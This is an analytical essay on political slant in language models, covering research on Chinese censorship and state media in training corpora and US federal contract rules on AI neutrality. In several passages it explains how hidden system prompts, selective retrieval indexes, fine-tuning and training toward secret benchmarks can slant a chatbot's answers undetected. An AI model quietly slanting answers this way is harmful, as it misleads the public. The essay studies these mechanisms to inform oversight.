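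The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and the academic group that developed it may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish cause. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the results are better evidence about the Measures than about the newer standard.

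The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, an earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did.

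CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, and its staff chose the list of talking points. Its findings are still credible because university researchers who asked different questions found differences in the same direction, though the two evaluations measured different things. CAISI treats more agreement with the talking points as a sign of more censorship, but a model that refused every question would agree with none of them.

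Later training can remove some of this behaviour. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A model that other developers derived from it said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

### State media in everyone's training data

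China's rules bind companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public. The Chinese state also influences American models that it doesn't regulate, because it produces so much of the Chinese text on the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six studies.

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

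The overall share understates the influence on political subjects. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name or term. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall figure. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of the matching text, much as with the Pravda network.

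Unlike CulturaX, the training data of the leading American models is not public, so Waight and colleagues gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed substantially more.

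To test whether the text found in the corpus changes a model's answers, the team ran the added-pretraining experiment on Llama 2 mentioned earlier. They trained separate copies of the model, which had seen little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, or a random sample of the remaining Chinese web text. They then gave each copy the same post-training in English, asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared the answers with those of a copy that had no added text.

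After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the articles had made no difference. With 144 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 73% to 87%. The figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, but some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both said it was. The copy trained on unscripted state media described China's system as a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted articles called China "a democratic country".

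All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable on average, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. The scripted and unscripted articles covered the same events, so subject matter alone cannot explain the difference in their effects. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, whose writing overlaps less with Chinese. The training affected answers in English too.

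The 80% figure is probably too high for a commercial model. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text in its training data to offset the articles, and it was trained on them at the end of its pretraining without other text mixed in. A commercial model is trained on many millions of Chinese pages and then goes through far more post-training. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

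They looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the Chinese and English prompts, translated into one language and without labels. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about Chinese politics, and about half the time for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures for Chinese politics were 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked.

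A final study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing found the same relationship in newer models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

These comparisons have other possible explanations. People writing in Chinese may be fonder of China than people writing in English, and countries without a free press differ from other countries in many ways. The Llama experiment is some evidence against the first explanation, because scripted articles had more effect than ordinary Chinese web text. But the state also censors ordinary web text in China, so no uncensored sample exists for comparison.

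Bladon and Bent's results seem to contradict this account. Alibaba's base model had learned mostly from Chinese text, yet it showed no preference for China until post-training. But the tests covered different subjects. State media write constantly about Chinese leaders and institutions, while Bladon and Bent used invented disputes between pairs of countries over issues such as airspace, trade and espionage.

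The tuned model's preference for China also depended heavily on the opponent. Its odds of siding with China were about 77 to 1 when the opponent was the United States and 2 to 1 when it was Indonesia. Tuning examples that reflected China's rivalries could have produced this pattern, but Alibaba has not published its tuning data.

Post-training by a regulated company and state text in the corpus could both slant a Chinese model. A corpus effect should be strongest in Chinese, as it was in the American models, while a company can tune its model to follow the same line in every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the second pattern, since Messing found it the most favourable to China of nine current models in both Chinese and English. Kimi does not fit it, because it repeated few talking points in English.

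### What an American agency controls

An American agency cannot screen a commercial model's whole training corpus, but it can choose much of what the model receives afterwards. The General Services Administration (GSA) defined what belongs to the customer in its March 2026 draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). GSA has since replaced that text, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports on the version it issued in October. The March definitions are still a useful guide. The June revision kept government ownership of data and custom work, according to PubKGroup, a news service on federal contracting.

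The draft defines "Data Inputs" as everything that the government submits to an AI system or that others create for it, including system prompts, documents and knowledge bases. "Custom Development" means changes made specifically for the government under the contract, including any that result from training or fine-tuning. The government would own both, while the supplier would keep the underlying system and base model.

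An agency could fine-tune a model on its own records. A benefits office, for example, might train one on questions from the public paired with the 20,000 letters that answered them. The model would learn the office's rules and format, but also which points its staff usually raise first and which they leave out. The tuned model would count as Custom Development, and the contractor would have to reserve it for the government and treat it as confidential.

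Choosing the document index is cheaper, and the agency can change it at any time. It can also add its own system prompt to the developer's. The March draft would bar the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it would not require the supplier to retrain the model. If a developer's policy forbade one-sided political persuasion, an agency could argue that the policy no longer applied to its version of the model.

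The agency can also control the system less directly, through tests. Under the March draft, the government could run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". It could test for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. It would not have to reveal the questions or the scoring method. It could send the results to the contractor and suspend use of the system until the contractor fixed any problems.

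A vendor can train towards such a test without seeing the questions, by changing the model or prompt and keeping each change that raises the score. Suppose the scoring key gives full marks to an answer that reports a department's figures and fewer to one that adds outside criticism. After several rounds the criticism would probably disappear, though nobody had asked the vendor to remove it. China's standard recommends using test questions to improve the model, while under the American draft a vendor could train towards the test just to keep its contract.

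According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform through which agencies try out AI tools. CAISI tested Chinese models by listing a government's talking points and counting how many a model agreed with. The same method would work with any list, so the results would depend heavily on who writes it.

Government ownership could also make the source of a slant harder to trace. The March draft would require the contractor to delete all government data and custom work when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. The contractor might then have no copy of the instruction or tuned model that caused the slant.

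### How accurate documents can produce a slanted answer

Suppose a trade department sets up a chatbot to answer the public's questions about a new tariff. Researchers have published eight sound studies of the tariff. Four found that it helped workers, for example by keeping steel plants open, and four found that it hurt them, for example by raising prices. The department puts the four favourable studies and its own press releases, all of them accurate, in the chatbot's index.

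When someone asks whether the tariff is good for workers, the search component can return only favourable passages. The rent-control index, with its missing documents, had a milder form of the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that most models' answers shift with the lean of the documents they receive, so the tariff answer will probably emphasise the benefits. The model may remember some criticism of tariffs from pretraining, but an instruction to answer only from the supplied documents would keep most of it out of the answer.

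Fine-tuning could reinforce the effect. If the department trained the model on its past replies to the public, which explained the reasons for the tariff, the model would learn to give those reasons first. Liu and colleagues showed how closely a tuned model can follow the mix of answers in its examples. A system prompt telling the model to "explain the benefits of department policy" would lead it to favor the policy in many of the remaining doubtful cases.

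The department then tests the chatbot by checking each statement against its own collection. Every statement is correct, so the chatbot passes. A truthfulness test that checks only individual statements cannot detect what the answer left out.

The omission can have a large effect on a reader. Imagine someone who starts with even odds that the tariff helps workers overall. Suppose a study is twice as likely to find a benefit if the tariff really helps as it is if the tariff does not, and the reverse is true for studies that find harm. Each favourable study then doubles the reader's odds, and each unfavourable one halves them. After all eight studies, the odds are

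2⁴ × (1/2)⁴ = 1,

so the reader is still undecided. After only the four favourable studies, they are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%. The reader has reached a confident conclusion from four accurate studies.

This calculation assumes that the reader treats the four studies as a fair sample. A reader who knew that the department would show only favourable studies, and that it could find four whether or not the tariff helped workers, would learn almost nothing from them. It therefore matters a great deal whether the chatbot writes "the department's research finds that the tariff helps workers" or simply "the tariff helps workers", because naming the department lets readers discount the claim.

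### Where the argument is weak

Many agencies have too little data, or the wrong kind, to change a model's politics. A few hundred policy memos would add almost nothing to a training corpus measured in terabytes. Training on political subject matter also has little effect unless the examples answer political questions, so an agency that tunes a model to sort forms or summarise inspection reports will probably not make it partisan. We can infer little from the 6,400 articles in the Llama experiment about the effect of an agency's English records, because the models that agencies buy were already trained on an enormous amount of English.

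The underlying model may also resist. Google's Gemma did in Kim and colleagues' retrieval experiment, and Alibaba's model partly did when Bladon and Bent instructed it to be neutral. An agency that wanted a particular line might therefore get it on some questions and not others, as xAI did when it edited Grok's prompt.

A large index is hard to slant, whether by accident or on purpose. To prevent America.gov's awkward first-day answers through the index alone, someone would have had to find and remove the pages on election fraud and climate change from about 29,000 government websites. Adding a short instruction or a filter would be much easier.

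The strongest objection is that agencies often have good reason to present their own position. A person who asks the tax agency whether a home office is deductible needs the agency's current rule, not a balanced review of what economists think the rule should be. An elected government may also explain and defend its policies, as governments have long done in speeches, leaflets and press releases. A chatbot that reports "the administration supports this tariff because it expects more factory jobs" gives the public accurate information about the government's position.

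But this objection only justifies presenting the government's position as the government's, not presenting a contested claim as a neutral finding or leaving out facts that a person needs to make a decision. A trade department's leaflet has the department's name on it, and most readers know what kind of document it is, but a chatbot that describes itself as politically neutral gives them less warning. If someone asks a department's chatbot for the arguments against a policy, it may reasonably include the department's reply to the critics, but it misleads them if it answers that there are no serious arguments.

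### Rules for the seller and for the buyer

The federal neutrality principle mainly restricts the companies that make and sell models. Under Executive Order 14319, as Vought quotes it, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the end user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. GSA's March draft places the corresponding duty on the contractor.

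Suppose an official writes "emphasise the benefits of the tariff" in a hidden system prompt. A member of the public who asks about the tariff has not prompted that judgment and cannot see it, so the exception does not seem to apply. But the official is not a developer, so on a plain reading the ban doesn't cover the official. If the official told the contractor to write the line instead, the contractor might be in breach for following its customer's instructions.

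The principle also requires, more broadly, that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", whoever configures them. The White House budget office's memo extends its requirements to any purchased model, regardless of how an agency modifies or uses it. But most of those requirements are terms for agencies to put in their contracts, and a contract term binds the seller. Under the memo, an agency may also ask a vendor about controls such as customisable system instructions, which the agency can use to correct a slant or add one.

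Defenders of the memo could reply that it does cover agencies' own work. Under the memo, an agency that develops a language model should document how it trained and evaluated the model, the model's built-in controls and how people can configure them, and how the agency handles user feedback. The memo refers agencies to the list of information they can request from vendors, which includes system prompts and bias test results. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report when a purchased model's outputs violate the principles.

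A written account from the people who chose the training data is better evidence of intent than anything an outsider could infer from the model's answers. An inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for it, and an official who knows this may hesitate to write a partisan instruction. The account could also protect an agency from unfair suspicion by showing, for example, that documents were missing from an index because their scans were unreadable.

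It is a weak restraint on the customer, though. The memo says that agencies "must" put the neutrality terms in their contracts, but only that documentation "is expected". It does not require agencies to publish the documentation, and the minimum contents do not mention the documents in an index. An agency that buys a finished model and adds only a prompt and a knowledge base could claim that it has not developed a model. The memo also exempts national security systems, although it encourages compliance where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

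An agency that acquires a free model under an open-source licence does not have to apply the memo's rules, although it should first check the model against the two principles. If it then fine-tuned the model on its own records and wrote a hidden prompt for it, there would be no vendor to hold to a contract. At most, the memo would call for the agency to keep a file describing what it had done.

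## The American ban on encoding partisan judgments, from order to contract clause

Executive Order 14319 restricts what federal agencies buy, not which chatbots companies sell to the public. Its ban on encoding partisan judgments therefore applies to a company only when an agency writes the ban into a contract. Officials reworded the ban several times as they turned the order into contract language, and GSA's latest clause no longer contains it.

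### The order and its exception

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. Vought summarises its purpose as giving agencies models with reliable outputs, "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". One of the order's examples is an image generator, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

The administration has a reasonable case. Federal employees have to keep party politics out of their work, and a model that drafts their letters or summarises public comments could introduce partisanship without anyone noticing. There was also evidence of a problem, since both Democrats and Republicans surveyed by Westwood and colleagues saw a slant in most companies' models. Like any customer, the government can ask for something better when it finds the same fault in most of an industry's products, and a company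 that would rather sell an openly partisan model can look for other buyers.

There is less evidence about much of the work agencies do, because researchers have usually asked models about subjects such as the death penalty, not about maintenance reports or visa forms. Vought partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

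Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality has two sentences. One requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". The other bans developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, except those that the user prompts or can readily see.

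A model can satisfy one of these sentences and fail the other. Suppose a model leans left because the developer's crawler happened to find more left-leaning pages. Nobody has intentionally encoded a judgment, but the model is not neutral, although a vendor could argue that an accidental lean does not "manipulate" anything. Suppose instead that a developer deliberately trains a model to present a carbon tax as the best climate policy, and explains this in a specification that every user can open. The exception probably covers this choice, because users can readily find out about it. But the sentence about neutral tools has no exception, so the model may still fail that one.

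The part of the exception about prompting is fairly easy to apply. An official preparing for a hearing can ask for the best conservative case against a bill, and the model can write it. "Readily accessible" is harder to apply because the order does not define it. A published system prompt probably qualifies, but a sentence deep in a technical report might not. Someone who uses an agency's chatbot may not even know which company's documents to look for.

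The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. Vought left the example out when he restated the principles that December. GSA later added it to a draft contract clause, then removed it.

### What an agency can ask a vendor

Vought's memo of 11 December 2025 requires agencies to get enough information from the vendor to decide whether a language model complies with the principles, and to include terms on compliance in each new solicitation or order for a language model. It does not set a minimum score on a bias test.

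Every agency must request at least four things: the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An email inbox is enough for the last. A model card usually covers the training process, known risks and test scores. Large developers already publish most of this material, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work, but the material may contain little about political slant.

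An agency can ask for more if its planned use seems to call for it, as Vought says a chatbot for the public might. The additional requests cover most of the ways a model can acquire a slant.

| Channel or feature | What an agency may request |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | Steps that affect factual accuracy; any training outside the United States; changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules |
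| System prompt | Instructions for answering when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation |
| Filters | The types of output that they restrict |
| Retrieval | Features that make the model cite its sources |
| Changes by another vendor | Added prompts, fine-tuning, classifiers and filters |
| The model's behaviour | Results and methods of bias tests, including paired prompts on political topics |

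An honest answer about foreign rules would reveal whether a Chinese developer had tuned its model to pass the state's tests. The list is less useful for finding an accidental slant because it omits the political mix of the training text and the guidelines for raters. A vendor could describe its work on accuracy in detail without disclosing that its example dialogues contained six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. But the items are only examples, and an agency could ask about the mix directly.

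The memo advises agencies not to demand model weights, which protects a developer's most valuable secret. The weights are billions of numbers, and an official would learn nothing about the model's politics by reading them. But a technical auditor who had the weights could keep an exact copy of the model and repeat a test on it months later. Without them, the agency depends on the vendor to keep the old version available.

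Vought also recognises that many agencies buy through a reseller or integrator, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. How much the agency can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The memo leaves agencies to take this into account when they apply the rules, but gives them no way to make the developer cooperate.

In the memo's strongest provision, Vought instructs agencies to label the relevant requirements as material, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A contract term is material if breaking it is serious enough to affect whether the customer has to pay or can end the contract. But the requirements he refers to seem to be the lists of disclosures, not neutrality itself. On that reading, a vendor would breach the contract by withholding a bias score but not by disclosing a poor one. An agency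 that wants to withhold payment because of the slant itself would need to add another term.

For contracts that already existed in December 2025, agencies should add the terms where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. An agency with a one-year contract from November 2025 might have waited until November 2026. The memo does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, such as a chatbot that helps its staff write invoices.

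### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department issued its version on 8 May 2026, in Acquisition Letter 2026-05 to its contracting officers. Agencies had until 11 March to update their policies. The letter came with a complete contract clause, which is stricter than the order in some respects.

The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments. Under the department's clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour, whatever the cause, so a contractor could be in breach even if the slant came accidentally from the training data. The clause also omits the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see, so publishing a partisan system prompt would not excuse a partisan default. Users can still ask for a particular perspective.

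This wording is easier to test than the order's, because nobody has to prove what a developer intended. Taken literally, though, it may be impossible to meet. "Viewpoint" could include the view that the 2020 election was stolen, and a truthful chatbot disfavours that view whenever someone asks who won. The department would presumably rely on the truth-seeking part of the clause, but the clause does not rank one principle above the other. A paired-prompt score would not settle whether a model complies either, because a model that fails 5% of pairs might disfavour both parties equally often or always the same one.

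The contractor must test for bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and check the system again every year. It is unclear who writes the tests, because the clause describes them as provided by the contractor but also as approved and defined by the government. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense. The contractor must also give advance notice of any changes it knows of to training data or filters that are likely to affect neutrality.

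Compliance is a condition of payment. If the department finds a material failure, it can give the contractor written notice and a deadline to correct it. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. A bad performance record can hurt a contractor's chances with other agencies, so the contractor could lose more than the original order was worth.

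These duties pass down to subcontractors at every tier, but the letter applies only when AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It also leaves out the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. The department says the policy is too complicated to apply to research without further guidance, so the clause doesn't yet apply to some of its most technically capable contractors.

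The letter restricts the government's own conduct a little more than Vought's memo does. The department will not "acquire, develop, deploy, or authorize" an AI system without documented compliance, whereas under the memo agencies are only expected to document models they develop. But the clause itself imposes duties on the contractor and none on an official who writes a hidden instruction.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

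A GSA clause matters more than a clause from a single department because other agencies order through GSA's contracts. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA intended the clause for government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of long-term agreements with pre-approved vendors.

GSA issued its first public draft on 6 March 2026 alongside a planned update to that schedule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Contractors objected, and GSA delayed the clause. Federal Schedules, a consultancy that helps firms sell to the government, reports in *GSA MAS Refresh 32* that the next schedule update, on 4 June, also left the clause out.

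The agency published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), mentions two possible next steps: a formal rule, or a deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published purchasing regulation. GSA chose the deviation first. It took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it from late September.

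| Subject | March draft | June draft | October deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | When the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Basic duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that developers build and monitor the model in line with both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
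| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suppliers | Contractor responsible for every service provider | Separate duties for four supplier roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Yes, but GSA must explain a finding of non-compliance before the contractor has to pay | Yes, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
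| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to remedy | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Besides restoring the DEI example, the March draft moved the duty under the order's ban from developers to the contractor and left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. An official could probably still ask for a speech in favour of one party, since a model that follows such a request has not necessarily had a judgment "encoded" in it. But the contractor would have to argue this, whereas the order had already settled it.

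The draft clause was less neutral because it named DEI as an example of dogma and gave no matching example from the right. A contractor reading it would have had more reason to search for left-leaning answers than for right-leaning ones. Removing the example fixed the wording, but an official could still enforce the clause in the same one-sided way.

The March draft had other open-ended terms. On request, a contractor would have to ensure that its system followed new White House budget office directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible", including ones issued after the contract began. The government could also terminate the contract and charge the contractor for removing the system, without notice or a chance to fix the problem. Vought's memo had connected termination with a vendor's refusal to take corrective action. The June draft added a notice and remedy period, which brought the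 clause closer to the policy it was meant to carry out.

The June draft also tried to assign each duty to the firm that could perform it. Crowell lists four roles. In a typical chatbot, one company trains the model, a second runs it on its servers, a third, the integrator, writes the prompt and builds the document index, and a fourth sells the finished product to the agency. GSA wrote a companion clause for each role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that these duties would apply to companies that had never signed a government contract.

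In October GSA dropped the roles, the neutrality principle and the ban. A contractor must now use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to respond to factual questions and put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, as Will quotes the clause. It must also acknowledge uncertainty. The duty closely follows the order's truth-seeking principle, but the quoted text omits the words "truthful" and "historical" and does not mention neutral, nonpartisan tools.

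The change from requiring a result to requiring an effort matters as much as the missing ban. Suppose a contractor compares three models, picks the most accurate, writes a careful prompt and tests the chatbot, but it still gives fuller answers about Democratic policies. The contractor may be in breach of the Energy Department's clause but has probably done enough to satisfy GSA's October clause.

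The final clause keeps parts of the earlier drafts. A contractor must still supply documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles. The contractor also has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that a contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation. To recognise an increase in bias, the contractor would need comparable test results from before and after the change, but changing the grader alone can move a score by several points.

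The October clause caps removal costs according to the size of the order, not the cost of the work. Suppose an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, then spends $800,000 on exporting its data, rebuilding its index and moving staff to another product. The contractor could owe the full $800,000 under the March draft, but at most $500,000 under the October clause. If the order were for $40,000 of chatbot licences, the cap would be $10,000, which might not cover the staff time. A small vendor can now estimate its worst case before it bids, but the agency has to pay any costs above the cap.

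### Can a contractor vouch for someone else's model?

Industry's most common complaint was about contractors' lack of control over the models they use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that most contractors use or integrate a model that another company trained, and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Contractors may also be unable to find out what they would have to certify. The June draft gave a contractor 30 days to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies, and the coalition replied that commercial developers typically don't share this information with their customers.

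Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to the government, made the same point, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's unpredictable model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and urged the agency to withdraw the draft.

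The contractors are right that they cannot vouch for the causes of a model's slant. A consultancy that builds a benefits chatbot can answer for its own prompt, index and filters. But it did not choose the training corpus, instruct the raters or build the reward model, and the developer may refuse to discuss any of them. If the contract covers intentional encoding, the consultancy would have to answer for the developer's intentions as well as its own.

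They are less convincing about the model's behaviour. The consultancy can run paired prompts on the finished chatbot, compare several models, add an instruction to be neutral and decline to sell a product that does badly. Manufacturers routinely answer for parts they bought from someone else, but they can hold their suppliers to a specification, such as the force a brake must withstand. The buyers and sellers of language models have not agreed on a specification for neutrality, so a contractor could pass its own test and fail the government's secret one.

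Open-weight models raised a different problem, because anyone can download them and their publishers may have no relationship with the contractor or the government. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, warned that the draft would exclude open-weight models from government contracts because their publishers could not accept the terms. It proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

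GSA largely accepted this. Under the October clause, duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. This suits the clause's main purpose, protecting data, but works less well for political slant. A company that trains an open-weight model decides how to pretrain and post-train it, but may never see government data and so have no duties. The clause does apply to a cloud company that hosts the model, even though that company may have had no influence on the model's slant. The prime contractor remains responsible, although it need only use "best efforts" when vetting its subcontractors.

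The coalition had asked for a similar reasonable-efforts standard wherever a contractor depended on information or commitments from a developer, and for protection from liability when the developer refused to cooperate. GSA adopted an efforts standard for the factual-answers duty, but the liability protection does not appear in the published accounts of the October clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but thought several provisions could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

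### Fears of political use

Some critics of the drafts were relieved in October. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to the principles and argued that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two civil-liberties groups, had joined others in a letter against the requirement. They did not oppose testing models for bias, and Corynne McSherry, the foundation's legal director, told Will that the government should do it. But she objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not explain. She feared that an agency could label a subject ideological and refuse to work with a company on that basis.

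The phrase is vague even if everyone applies it in good faith. Suppose someone asks a farm agency's chatbot why droughts have become more common in their area, and it mentions climate change. A user who asked only about rainfall might call that unsolicited, and an official who disputes the science might call it ideological. Another official might call it ideological to leave climate change out. The agency that writes the benchmark decides which answer passes, and it can keep the scoring method secret if GSA has retained that part of the March draft.

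Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, saw a similar risk in the new duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, because an administration could interpret those words broadly to pressure vendors. Anex-Ries still thought the shorter clause left "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the earlier drafts. I agree, but I have a reservation about suspension.

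In the June draft, GSA could suspend a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be one. Now it can suspend a system at any time. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers doesn't have to show that the contractor broke a rule. A vendor paid per use could lose income immediately, and might change the answers just to get the system running again. The ban on partisan encoding at least gave the vendor a standard to argue about.

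The suspension right also has an ordinary explanation. A government needs to be able to switch off a chatbot quickly if it gives dangerous medical advice or leaks data, without first proving who was at fault. Private customers often want the same freedom. A narrower clause could keep that emergency power but require the government to give a written reason within a few days, especially when the reason concerns politics.

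The breadth of the wording should also worry the administration's supporters. The next president could use the same clause to test for a different list of ideological content. A benchmark that penalised chatbots for mentioning DEI could later penalise them for mentioning school choice, without any change to the contract.

### What still applies

The ban remains in effect despite its removal from GSA's clause. An executive order binds the agencies that answer to the president, and Tillipman notes that this one still requires them to buy only models that follow the principles. Vought's memo also remains in force until December 2027 unless the budget director extends it or ends it sooner. A seller, however, is bound by the terms of its contract.

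Two agencies with the same duty under the order can therefore buy the same model through GSA and get different protection. If the Energy Department adds its own clause, the vendor must avoid a partisan default or risk losing payment. If an agency relies only on GSA's clause, the vendor must make reasonable efforts towards factual answers, supply some documents on request and let the agency run tests or suspend the system, but it has no contractual duty to be neutral.

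It is debatable whether GSA's clause satisfies the memo, which requires terms "addressing compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles". GSA could argue that the clause addresses compliance through the duty on factual answers, the documentation and the tests for ideological content. But although the clause allows testing for a slant, it does not require the vendor to promise neutrality. A cautious agency would add a neutrality term to each order, which would bring back many of the problems that contractors thought they had escaped.

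The present arrangement may not last, since Will describes the deviation as policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule on 6 November 2026, in an update called Refresh 34, but it is unclear whether the agency met that date. GSA had not issued the formal rule by late November, according to a blog post by Zava (2026), *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's provisions on notice of model changes, access to the successor model and tests run by the customer, all of which would be useful without any rule on ideology. GSA could use the rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment, to restore the ban or to remove the remaining references to the principles.

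## Could the ban be enforced? A worked dispute

No court seems to have decided a case about the ban on encoding partisan judgments, so this section uses a hypothetical dispute to show what evidence such a case would need and who would hold it.

Suppose a federal education agency buys a chatbot to answer questions from parents and school officials. An integrator builds it on another company's model and writes the system prompt. The agency chooses the documents the chatbot can retrieve, which are 3,000 of the agency's own reports from the past fifteen years. Many users ask about school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. Republicans generally support vouchers more than Democrats do.

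GSA dropped the ban from its October clause, but the agency in this dispute has added the June version to its order. That version, as quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, forbids a contractor to "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs through any of the channels.

Six months later the government tests the chatbot with 1,000 paired prompts about vouchers. The critic of vouchers gets the better answer in 450 pairs and the supporter in 150, and the other 400 are ties. The lean score is

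(450 − 150) / 1,000 = 0.30,

where 0 would mean equal treatment. The agency then notifies the integrator that it has broken the ban.

### What the agency would have to prove

| Element | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A partisan judgment | The test questions, the answers, the grader's reasons and a fuller collection of voucher research | Mostly the agency |
| Encoding | Tests with parts of the system removed; saved versions of the prompt, index and model | Integrator (prompt and search software), agency (index), developer (model) |
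| The contractor's own act | The contract, edit histories and messages about who chose what | Integrator and agency |
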